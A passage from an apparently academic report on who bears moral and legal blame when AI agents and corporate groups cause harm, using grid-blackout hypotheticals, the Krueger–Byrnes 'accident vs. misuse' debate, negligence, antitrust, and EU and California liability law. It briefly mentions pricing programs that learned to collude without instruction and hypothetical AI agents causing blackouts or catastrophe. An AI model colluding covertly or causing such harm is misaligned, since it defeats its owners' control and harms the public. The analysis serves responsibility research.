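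Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, finds arguments like this one for group responsibility inconclusive because their proponents pay too little attention to whether individuals assessed the reasons badly. B wrongly thought that testing was adequate, and she was negligent if the test report was in her papers and she didn't read it. C may have been negligent in assessing how serious a failure would be. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, goes further and argues that analysing the individuals accounts for all of the responsibility.

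Another reason to look hard at B and C is that each was in the minority on the question that decided her vote. Suppose that each director gets each question right 70 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers to each question were equally likely beforehand. Before she hears from her colleagues, B should think there is a 70 per cent chance that a failure would be serious and a 30 per cent chance that testing was inadequate. If the two questions are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent.

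Then she learns how the others voted. Two directors think testing was inadequate and one thinks it was fine, so one opinion on each side cancels out, leaving one that it was inadequate. Her estimate of the chance that testing was inadequate should rise to 70 per cent. The same calculation leaves the chance of a serious failure at 70 per cent, and the chance of both is now 49 per cent. If B understands this and still votes to release, she is consciously taking a large risk and is reckless unless she has a very good reason. If it never occurs to her that her colleagues might know something, she is more plausibly negligent.

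Directors may also have more control over the outcome than the paradox suggests. *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) argues that members of groups in general behave strategically, so they control which attitudes the group forms and are responsible for what follows. Under the rule where the board votes only on the reasons, B could get the release she wants by pretending to think that a failure wouldn't be serious. The board would then decide by two votes to one that it wouldn't be. If B knows this and votes honestly, it is harder for her to say that the procedure gave her no control over the decision.

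A, by contrast, was honest and right, and she could not have stopped the release by changing her vote. At most she seems culpable for something smaller, such as seeing that the board had contradicted itself and saying nothing. So it would be wrong to blame all three simply because they sit on the same board.

The case for blaming the board itself is strongest when B and C were careful too. Suppose B relied on a competent engineer who was mistaken about the tests, and C relied on a competent expert who was mistaken about the dangers. Then neither director was negligent, but the board made the wrong decision even though a majority was right about each question. Whoever chose the voting procedure might be to blame if she should have anticipated this. If nobody should have anticipated it, either the board is responsible or nobody is. Blaming the board seems reasonable if it could have noticed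 and corrected the contradiction, but there are probably few cases where only the board is to blame.

### Many hands

In this vote, B and C could each have stopped the release by changing sides. If the board instead had nine directors, three who think like each of A, B and C, the vote would be six to three for release. If any one of the six changed her mind, the board would still release the system by five to four. Everyone who voted for release could truthfully say that her own vote made no difference.

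Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. In 2012, Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, using climate change as their example, defined the problem more narrowly as one that arises when a collective is morally responsible for something but none of its individual members is.

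List retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures. But nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster, and List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility.

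An individualist can reply that blame and harm needn't match in size. A driver's moment of inattention can kill a family, and fifty small lapses can sink a ferry, even if nobody does anything as bad as the result. If so, the feeling that some blame is missing may only reflect how terrible the harm was.

Thompson did not think that many hands excuse anyone. He wanted to judge officials one by one, by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In 2014 he put more weight on responsibility for how organisations are designed. That emphasis seems right for the ferry company. If a company's procedures let everyone assume that somebody else has checked, an investigator can ask who set them up, who was supposed to review them and who had complained. She may still find that nobody is very culpable, but she shouldn't conclude this from the number of people involved.

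### Taking part in what others do

The directors who said that their votes made no difference relied on the common assumption that a person is accountable for a harm only if her own action made a difference to it. Christopher Kutz rejects this assumption in his book *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrews took part that each made very little difference to the destruction. Kutz argues that a person who intentionally participates in what others do is accountable for it, whatever difference her own action makes.

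In Kutz's sense, people participate intentionally when they act intending to do their part in something a group does. This requires less than Bratman's shared intention, since a junior engineer can intend to do her part in a launch without caring whether it succeeds. All six directors who voted for release easily meet Kutz's condition. The twelve companies that follow a common signal don't, because none of them intends its cuts as a contribution to something the group does. So membership in a bloc doesn't by itself settle who is complicit either.

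The most serious objection is that a person who made no causal contribution does not seem complicit. John Gardner argued in 2007 that accomplices make a difference through the people they help or encourage. A tenth director might mail a vote for release that arrives a week after the launch. She meant to take part but did nothing to bring about the launch. She may deserve criticism for her carelessness, but holding her accountable for the blackout is odd.

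Kutz's principle also has an awkward result for the directors who voted against the launch. They agreed to abide by a majority vote, so in one sense they intentionally took part in the decision. Their later actions matter a great deal, because a director who helps run the launch after losing the vote is participating in it, while one who resigns and warns the customers is not.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributed, what she knew, how free she was and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. This is less tidy than Kutz's principle but more useful for judging a bloc, because every factor except the badness of the main wrong can differ between members.

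### Responsibility gaps

So far, a person has always been close to the decision. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could change that. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine keeps learning, Matthias wrote, the manufacturer or operator is in principle unable to predict what it will do, and so can't be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

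List doubts, with good reason, that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. A company may be unable to predict which line its agent will overload but still know that the agent is unpredictable. If it puts the agent in charge of a hospital's power supply anyway, it is taking a known risk. Not knowing the details doesn't excuse the company much, just as it doesn't much excuse someone who fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom the bullet will hit.

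Some responsibility gaps may remain despite this reply. List describes a case where the operators, developers, owners and regulators were all diligent and an AI system still caused harm. He borrows Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a responsibility gap exists when a minimal agent, which can act but can't bear responsibility, does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The last condition separates gaps from bad luck. If a human operator would also have been blameless for trusting a flawed fitting, there is no responsibility gap when an AI agent trusts it.

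These gaps resemble those created by the problem of many hands, an analogy Hein Duijf explored in a talk at TU Delft's *Collectives and AI systems* workshop. List acknowledges that the comparison fails in one respect. Humans make up a company, so what it does depends on what they do. But humans usually only bring an AI system into existence and start it running, much as parents bring a child into existence, and parents aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do.

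However, unlike parents, AI developers can choose a system's goals, test it and decide whether to release it to customers. List himself thinks designers, owners and operators have a duty of care before a system goes into use and may be responsible for harms afterwards.

To prevent responsibility gaps, List would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there is an independent justification for holding the group responsible. This second point is fair about blame in particular, because signing an agreement to pay for whatever its agents do doesn't make a company careless.

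### When an AI system has a vote

Suppose first that one board member, C, is an AI system and that A and B are human. If C can't deserve blame, B is still as culpable as she was before. She could have stopped the release, and it makes little difference to her culpability that the other vote came from a machine. The people who gave C a vote also become more important, especially if they knew that it was bad at judging how serious a failure would be.

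Suppose that B and C are both AI systems. The only human on the board voted to stop, so no human director voted for the release that blacked out the city. Someone still gave two AI systems a majority on a question of public safety, and in List's terms that person played an authorising or a design role. Whether she is culpable depends on what she could have known about the systems. If she had years of evidence that they were more careful than human directors, she may be blameless, and the case would be a good candidate for a real responsibility gap.

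One might try to close the gap by blaming the AI systems. List thinks they could in principle meet his three conditions, and that electronic hardware doesn't in itself prevent this. In 2021 he thought early AI systems didn't come close. Today's language models can discuss at length whether a release would be wrong, and they often change their answer when somebody gives them a reason. This seems to be some evidence that they can make moral judgments, but it isn't conclusive. A system might produce good moral arguments that don't affect its decisions, so an investigator would want to know whether they do.

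Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of how intentional an automated decision-maker's behaviour was, to help settle responsibility after unintended harm. Such measures might show which outcome a system was pursuing, but they would not by themselves establish that it deserved blame for pursuing it.

Another possibility is to blame the board, as a group agent made up of one human and two machines. The programme for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), an event in Oxford, included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such mixed groups can be blameworthy. One reason to doubt that they can is that a company may be able to respond to moral criticism only because some of its members can. Replacing those members with AI systems that can't would then gradually remove the company's fitness for blame. List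 answers that fitness for blame depends on whether the organisation responds to reasons, however it does so. On that view, an investigator has to find out whether someone could have raised an objection and whether the board could have acted on it, since she can't infer anything from the number of humans on the board.

Replacing three human directors with AI systems doesn't change the bloc, because the three can still agree on a release and carry it out. But the blame may move from the directors to whoever appointed the AI systems.

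### Does "accident" sound blameless?

The older division of AI risk into misuse, accident and structural harm may not be a better guide to blame than blocs are. David Krueger, who devised the headcount scheme with Critch, criticized part of that division in January 2023, in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. He expects people to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, and he thinks that calling the result an "accident" absolves them. He also rejects "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He writes that most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

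Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, saw no reason why an accident should absolve anyone. In his example, a driver shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and drives through the front door of an IKEA. It is natural to say that he did it accidentally and also to blame him. Byrnes also pointed out that the official commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame.

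Rohin Shah, the first author of the scheme that separates mistakes from misalignment, thought that "accident" could even imply more blame than "structural". When a company sells a technology, calling a failure an accident leads people to ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful.

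These few examples show only that the word "accident" can be understood either way. Another commenter replied to Byrnes that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it sounds like an excuse. Byrnes eventually allowed that some people may understand it as Krueger does, and agreed that accident and misuse don't make a good dichotomy for existential risk. He thinks that if two countries' AI systems fight a war and everyone dies in the crossfire, the deaths may be neither accident nor misuse.

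Krueger and Byrnes disagreed more substantially about intention. Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". When Rob Bensinger described the distinction as one between harms developers intended and harms they didn't, Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of their actions.

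According to the doctrine of double effect, an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is only foreseen. The usual example compares a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale with a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that just as many civilians next door will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have both denied that intentions affect whether an act is permissible in this way. But intentions can still affect what we should think of the person. The pilot who bombs the factory would be relieved to learn that the civilians had already left, whereas the pilot who wanted to kill them would have failed.

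The distinction between intended and foreseen harm is worth keeping when we judge culpability, but it doesn't make foreseen harm innocent. Krueger's phrase also covers two cases. If a company knows its agent will black out a hospital and accepts this to save money, the blackout is a known side effect in the full sense. If executives know only that there is a one in ten chance of a blackout, it is a known risk. Most of the behaviour that worries Krueger seems to be of the second kind, and "reckless" describes it better than "accident" or "misuse".

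Bensinger also objected to the word "recklessness". Researchers who don't feel reckless may decide that "recklessness risk" has nothing to do with them, and the term could draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the properties of the AI. These are good reasons not to name a field of technical research after a state of mind, but weaker reasons to leave state of mind out of an investigation, because investigators can check what a developer knew without asking whether she felt reckless.

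Bensinger's classification shows why a separate check is necessary. If someone tried to use AI to become a dictator, failed to control it and caused a catastrophe, Bensinger would count this as an accident, because events would unfold much as they do in other accidents. That may be sensible for someone studying how AI systems fail, but it puts the would-be dictator in the same category as a careful engineer who had bad luck.

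The older categories track culpability somewhat better than blocs do. Of the four blackouts, "misuse" describes the one that the executives ordered, and "accident" covers the gamble, the neglect and the bad luck. If all four are equally likely, an investigator starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which one happened. Learning that there was a single bloc removes none of it, because the bloc was the same in all four. Learning whether it was misuse or an accident leaves her, on average, with ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If she also learns whether anyone knew of the danger, she can separate the gamble from the other two accidents, which leaves an average of half a bit. To remove that, she would have to find out whether a reasonable company would have inspected the line.

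## How the law treats coordination, intent and carelessness

Courts often have to decide what a reasonable company would have done, what people wanted, what they knew, or whether they were acting together, though rarely all of these in the same case. A prosecutor who charges an executive with killing someone has to prove the executive's state of mind, but it may not matter whether anyone else took part. Someone who sues a cartel has to prove an agreement, but may not need to prove much about motives.

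### Criminal law and the four blackouts

The *Model Penal Code* has no legal force of its own, but it has influenced the culpability provisions of twenty-five American states. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of those states.

Under the Code, a prosecutor has to prove a state of mind for each material element of an offence, and it can differ between elements. Suppose a man who depends on a ventilator at home dies in the blackout. The executives who ordered the blackout cut off the power purposely but did not want him or anyone else to die. If they were practically certain that nine hours without electricity would kill somebody among two million people, they caused a death knowingly, which is murder under the Code. If they saw only a substantial risk of death, they were reckless about it, and the crime would usually be manslaughter. A record that the executives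 "acted intentionally" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the result they intended.

The executives who gambled were reckless about the blackout and probably about deaths too. Recklessness requires a risk serious enough that ignoring it is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act. Accepting a one in ten chance of losing the line just to avoid buying expensive power seems to qualify. Refusing to read the engineer's warning wouldn't have protected them, because under the Code someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it doesn't.

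The company that forgot its inspection is a harder case. Criminal negligence also requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so a lapse that would make the company liable in a civil suit may not be a crime. Where a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so forgetting isn't enough. Forgetting is also an omission, which is criminal only if the offence covers omissions or some other law, such as a rule requiring yearly inspections, imposes a duty to act.

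Nobody was culpable in the unlucky blackout, so almost no criminal offence applies. The Code allows strict liability, or liability without fault, only for minor offences called violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. A legislature could fine every company whose line fails, whatever the cause, and this company would then have to pay.

Companies can also commit crimes, since the Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant. For most serious crimes, the company's state of mind under the Code is that of its board and senior managers, who can also make it liable by recklessly tolerating the crime. Federal courts usually go further and attribute to a company what any employee does within her job and partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court even let a jury add together what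 different employees knew. A prosecutor might try this if one director knew that a failure would be serious and another knew that the testing was poor. Courts have been much less willing to combine different people's states of mind to establish that a company acted with a purpose.

### The Hand formula

Civil negligence usually leads to damages instead of punishment, and ordinary carelessness is enough. Learned Hand, an American judge, set out a well-known test for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee who looked after it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone on board depended on the burden of doing so (B), the probability of harm otherwise (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

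B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best understood as how much the precaution would lower the probability of harm. Suppose a blackout would cause $50 million of harm, counting deaths and injuries as well as property. This figure and those below are invented.

| Blackout | Precaution the company left out | B | P | P × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled | Buying power from elsewhere that evening | $300,000 | 10% | $5 million |
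| Neglected | The yearly inspection | $40,000 | 1% | $500,000 |
| Unlucky | X-raying every fitting on the network | $3 million | 0.01% | $5,000 |

The company was negligent in the first two cases but not in the third. The formula treats the gamble and the forgotten inspection alike, although only the executives who gambled knew about the danger. American courts can account for that difference by awarding punitive damages for recklessness on top of compensation. The formula doesn't fit the ordered blackout, because the executives who ordered it wanted the loss, and the law has separate rules for intentional harm.

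Judges and juries rarely have figures like these, and a slightly different guess about P can reverse the answer. The formula is more useful for showing which facts matter than for settling a close case.

The Hand formula also gives strange results when many companies contribute to one harm. Suppose a dozen companies each save $50,000 a year by cutting spare capacity, and that if all of them do it there is a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million blackout. Once eleven have made the cut, the grid is already so short of capacity that the twelfth could lower the chance by only 0.05 percentage points by keeping its own. P × L for that company is $25,000, less than the $50,000 it would have to spend, so under the formula it isn't negligent. The same is true of each of the others. But if all twelve kept their spare capacity, they would spend $600,000 and avoid an expected loss of $5 million.

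The answer depends on whether we apply the formula to one company or to all twelve. If the companies had agreed on the cuts, a court could ask whether their joint plan was reasonable, and on these numbers it wasn't. Without an agreement, there is no joint plan to assess. Knowing about the bloc would therefore help a court here, even though the question is about carelessness.

### Conspiracy

Criminal conspiracy requires both coordination and a purpose. Under the Code, a person commits conspiracy by agreeing with someone else to commit a crime or help with it, with the purpose of bringing the crime about. If the crime is a less serious one, one of them must also have taken some step towards it.

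Executives of three power companies who agree by telephone to black out a region are conspirators. If each company decides to switch off a line without speaking to the others, hoping to cause the same blackout, the companies have not conspired with each other, though their executives may still be guilty of other crimes.

The executives who gambled also met and agreed on a plan, but the plan was to run a line at high load, and they hoped it would hold. They did not intend to commit a crime, so they did not conspire to commit one, even if they were later guilty of manslaughter. An investigator who knew only that they had acted as a bloc could not tell whether to charge them with conspiracy.

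In US federal cases, a conspirator can be guilty of any reasonably foreseeable crime that another conspirator commits to further their plan. The rule comes from *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's conviction for tax offences that his brother Walter had committed as part of their joint scheme. There was no evidence that Daniel took a direct part in the offences, and he was in prison for some of that time. The Model Penal Code rejects the rule, and it seems harsh to convict someone because they belonged to a conspiracy and could have foreseen the crime.

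### Antitrust

Antitrust law depends on coordination much more directly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It doesn't cover what a company does entirely on its own.

Courts therefore need a way to decide whether businesses count as one actor or several. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single actor under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and can't conspire with each other. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), it held that the league's teams were separate actors when they licensed their trademarks through a joint company, because each had its own interests and could have made its own decisions. At least for businesses, this is a better test of what counts as one stakeholder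 than Critch and Krueger's headcount.

Once a court has identified separate companies, it asks whether they agreed. The leading case on what a complaint must contain is the US Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007). Customers sued the large regional telephone companies, which had all resisted new competitors in their own territories and stayed out of one another's. The chief executive of one had remarked that competing in another's territory might make a quick dollar but "that doesn't make it right". The Court ordered the complaint dismissed because each company might have acted the same way for its own reasons. Parallel conduct can be evidence of an agreement, even a tacit one, but the complaint must include other facts that suggest the companies agreed.

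The Court also repeated that "conscious parallelism" is not unlawful in itself. The term describes a few large sellers who watch each other's prices and keep them high because they realise they will all do better without a price war. Donald Turner, whom the Court quoted, argued in 1962 that a judge couldn't sensibly order a seller to ignore what it knows about its rivals. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high in this way have in effect accepted each other's offers, and that the law could treat this as an agreement. Courts have mostly followed Turner, but the law firm Faegre Drinker wrote while *Twombly* was pending that federal courts had struggled to define what is needed to prove an agreement.

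Under *Twombly*, some real agreements will probably go undiscovered, because the best evidence of an agreement is usually in the companies' own messages, and customers can't normally demand those until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The Court thought this limit was justified because searching the records of huge companies is so expensive that defendants may settle even weak cases.

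Under Section 1, the three power companies that telephoned each other are in serious legal trouble. The three that each caused a shortage without speaking to the others are not, although their executives wanted the same thing. Motive matters much less in a civil case, since a plaintiff can win by proving either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. In price-fixing cases, courts reject the defense that the price was reasonable. Civil antitrust law is thus the best legal case for sorting harms by blocs, because liability depends on who acted with whom, and one group can be liable when another with identical aims is not.

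The fit isn't perfect, because a coordination bloc is broader than an agreement. If a dozen companies watch one another and settle on a common trigger for cutting supply, they are a bloc, but they may only be engaged in conscious parallelism rather than an agreement. Rivals who could fix prices by telephone are already a bloc, but they break no law until they do it.

Criminal antitrust law does take state of mind into account. In the 1970s, six large makers of gypsum board, a material for interior walls, and some of their executives faced charges of price fixing. The companies had phoned one another to check what a rival was offering a particular customer. They claimed they needed to do this to comply with another statute, which let a company offer one customer a lower price if it was matching a competitor's. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had affected prices, the law presumed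 the companies had intended that effect.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a jury in a criminal case can't presume intent from an effect on prices. It must find a guilty state of mind from the evidence before it convicts. One reason was that anticompetitive conduct can look much like ordinary business, so executives who feared punishment for honest mistakes might also avoid useful conduct. The Court contrasted this with rules against contaminated food, where a little too much caution by producers does no harm.

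However, the Court in *Gypsum* defined "intent" broadly, holding that it can be enough to know the probable consequences of one's actions. The requirement is weaker still for outright price-fixing. In *United States v. Thomas J. Gillen*, a coal company president argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly refused to treat intent as an element of the offence. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 1979, holding that proof of knowingly joining a price-fixing conspiracy is enough to establish intent. So even in criminal antitrust law, prosecutors who prove the bloc have sometimes proved most of what they need to about the defendant's state of mind.

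*Gypsum* also made it easier to leave a bloc. The trial judge had recognised withdrawal from the conspiracy only if a defendant notified every other member or informed the authorities. The Supreme Court held that other acts against the conspiracy's aim could also count, if the defendant communicated them in a way reasonably likely to reach the other members.

### Shared pricing software

Landlords and hotels now often buy pricing recommendations from the same software company. They may never speak to each other, but the software may have data on what they all charge. American courts have had to decide when this amounts to an agreement.

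In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Each letter listed all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew they were being invited into a common scheme and went along with it had formed an unlawful conspiracy, even if they never discussed it among themselves.

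In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants proceed with a similar claim against RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software, and many large landlords. The evidence of an agreement he found most persuasive was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data, knowing that competitors would do the same and that the software would use all of it. A judge in Washington State reached much the same result a year later in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*. But the Tennessee judge wanted to weigh the actual effects of such an agreement on competition, while the Washington judge was prepared to treat it as price-fixing, which is unlawful whatever its effects.

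Guests at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had less success with a complaint that the hotels had licensed the same pricing software. A federal judge found no plausible agreement among the hotels. The guests then dropped that claim and argued on appeal that the licences themselves restrained trade. The appeals court rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* in August 2025, because the licences did not oblige the hotels to accept the software's recommendations or to share confidential information with one another.

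So using the same software is not enough, but pooling private data while knowing that competitors are doing the same may well be. The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025 draws a similar line. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when generating recommendations, and could train its models on that data only if it is at least a year old.

These cases also show that a court can't always establish that a bloc exists without examining what people knew. A landlord who believed that the software used only public listings would have shared her data without joining a bloc. Knowledge is therefore evidence of an agreement, even where the plaintiffs don't have to prove a bad motive.

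Two state laws have tightened the rules on algorithmic pricing. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was probably illegal already. It also bans coercing others into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. Perhaps more importantly, it makes complaints under California's antitrust statute easier to bring, because a plaintiff has to make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

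New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It covers software with a "coordinating function", which collects data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who follows these recommendations knowingly or with reckless disregard breaks the law. Liability therefore depends on both coordination and culpability. The software must link several landlords, who form a kind of bloc, but a landlord who had no reason to suspect what the software was doing isn't liable.

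Both laws target software that competitors share. In experiments, separate pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without sharing data or being told to collude, and neither law clearly covers this behavior.

### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products from 9 December itself under neither law, because the old directive covers only products from before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, which took its final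 form in May 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. Twelve grid agents that all cut supply at the same signal might therefore be defective even if each works well alone.

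The directive is about defects, so if a patient dies in the unlucky blackout, the manufacturer of the flawed fitting is probably liable even though nobody was careless. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this is hard to show for a flaw that an X-ray would have found. Individual countries can remove this defence in some circumstances.

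In the ordered blackout, the routing agent may have done what its owners told it to do. People are arguably entitled to expect grid software to refuse to black out a region. If a court disagreed, the agent wouldn't be defective, and victims of the most culpable company would have no claim against the agent's maker under the directive. They could still sue under national laws on fault, which the directive leaves in place.

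Building the agent in-house would not exempt the company, because anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as its manufacturer. But the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage, so it doesn't cover a shop's loss of an evening's trade. The damage it covers includes death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't for professional use.

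Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be very difficult with a complex AI system, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

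Liability depends very little on coordination. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them, even if the companies never agreed on anything or had never heard of each other. They can sort out their shares afterwards. A company's liability to the victim also stays the same even if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

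The directive would divide Critch and Krueger's Groups A and B on different grounds. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. If Group B released its algorithm as a hobby, it would owe nothing under the directive, even if one of its members had wanted a disaster. Group A ran a commercial service and could well be liable for how its system behaved after absorbing the algorithm. Much would depend on whether Group A still controlled the system, for example through the ability to update it.

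### Fault and intended purpose in Europe

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. A victim would still have had to show that a company had broken a duty of care. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, the court could then have presumed that it had. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on carelessness with AI therefore still fall mostly under each country's own law.

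The AI Act of 2024 mainly aims to prevent harm, and a victim can't use it by itself to claim compensation. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in instructions, advertising and technical documents. In practice, an inspector can find the intended purpose by reading what the company has published and filed, without having to find out what its engineers privately wanted.

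"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It doesn't require a bad motive, so a tired operator who uses a routing agent on a type of line it wasn't built for is misusing it, though this isn't what "misuse" usually means in classifications of AI risk. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, to assess the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. This duty concerns what providers ought to anticipate, so it is closer to negligence than to intent.

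Actual intent still matters in a few places. Authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Act's ban on manipulative AI covers systems that have the objective or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. As in civil antitrust law, proving the effect can be enough without proving the objective.

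### "The AI did it"

In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. He couldn't, and when he complained, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes the case in its analysis of a bill against such arguments, but acknowledges that the committee knew of no defendant who had used one successfully.

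California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or organisations. Lawmakers made this explicit after the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

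AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create liability. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, victims still have to prove everything their claim normally requires. They have to prove fault if they sue for negligence, and usually a defect if they sue over a product.

It is not clear how much the law limits what defendants can argue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers can't foresee, and that courts may therefore struggle to apply concepts such as foreseeability and blame. But defendants may still argue about foreseeability. A power company can't argue that its agent overloaded the line on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this, and in many trials the two arguments will rest on the same evidence.

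AB 316 stops a company from citing what philosophers call a responsibility gap merely because a machine made the last decision. The gap remains when everyone was careful. The law applies the same way whether the company built the agent alone or with ten others, except when a court divides the fault among them.

### What a court can do with a bloc label

The rules differ a good deal in how much use they make of each kind of information.

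| Area of law | Does it matter whether people acted together? | Does it matter what they wanted or knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Usually not | Yes |
| Criminal conspiracy | Yes | Yes |
| Civil antitrust (Section 1) | Yes | Mostly as evidence |
| Criminal antitrust (Section 1) | Yes | Yes, though knowingly joining a price-fixing agreement may be enough |
| New York's law on rent software | Yes, through the software | Yes, at least recklessness |
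| Civil negligence | Sometimes | Less than what they should have known |
| EU product liability | No | Usually not |

A reliable bloc label would help most in cases under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A court could use it to tell whether it was dealing with one company or several, and as strong evidence of whether several companies had agreed. In a conspiracy case, it would help a prosecutor prove agreement but not intent. In a negligence case, it might show whether there was a joint plan that a court could assess for reasonableness.

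The bloc label can't establish which crime a death amounts to, whether a precaution was worth taking or whether a product was defective. The bloc is the same in all four blackouts, yet a single company could face anything from a murder charge to no liability.

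## Experiments on blame and on coordination without instruction

Most people have never read the Model Penal Code, but they still have opinions about who deserves blame for a blackout. Psychologists study such opinions by changing one detail of a story at a time and checking whether people's judgments change. Economists have let pricing programs compete in simulated markets to see whether the programs coordinate when nobody tells them to. If they do, coordination among AI systems is weaker evidence of what their owners wanted than an investigator might think.

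### Belief, desire and outcome

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked volunteers on a website to judge short stories about harm. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the piece. The story varies whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the hand is burned or her partner happens to let go and escapes injury. This gives eight versions, and Cushman wrote eight versions of seven other stories in the same way. Each question went to 160 people, who answered on a scale from one to seven.

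Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in average ratings came from each factor. Random error and interactions between factors accounted for the rest.

| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
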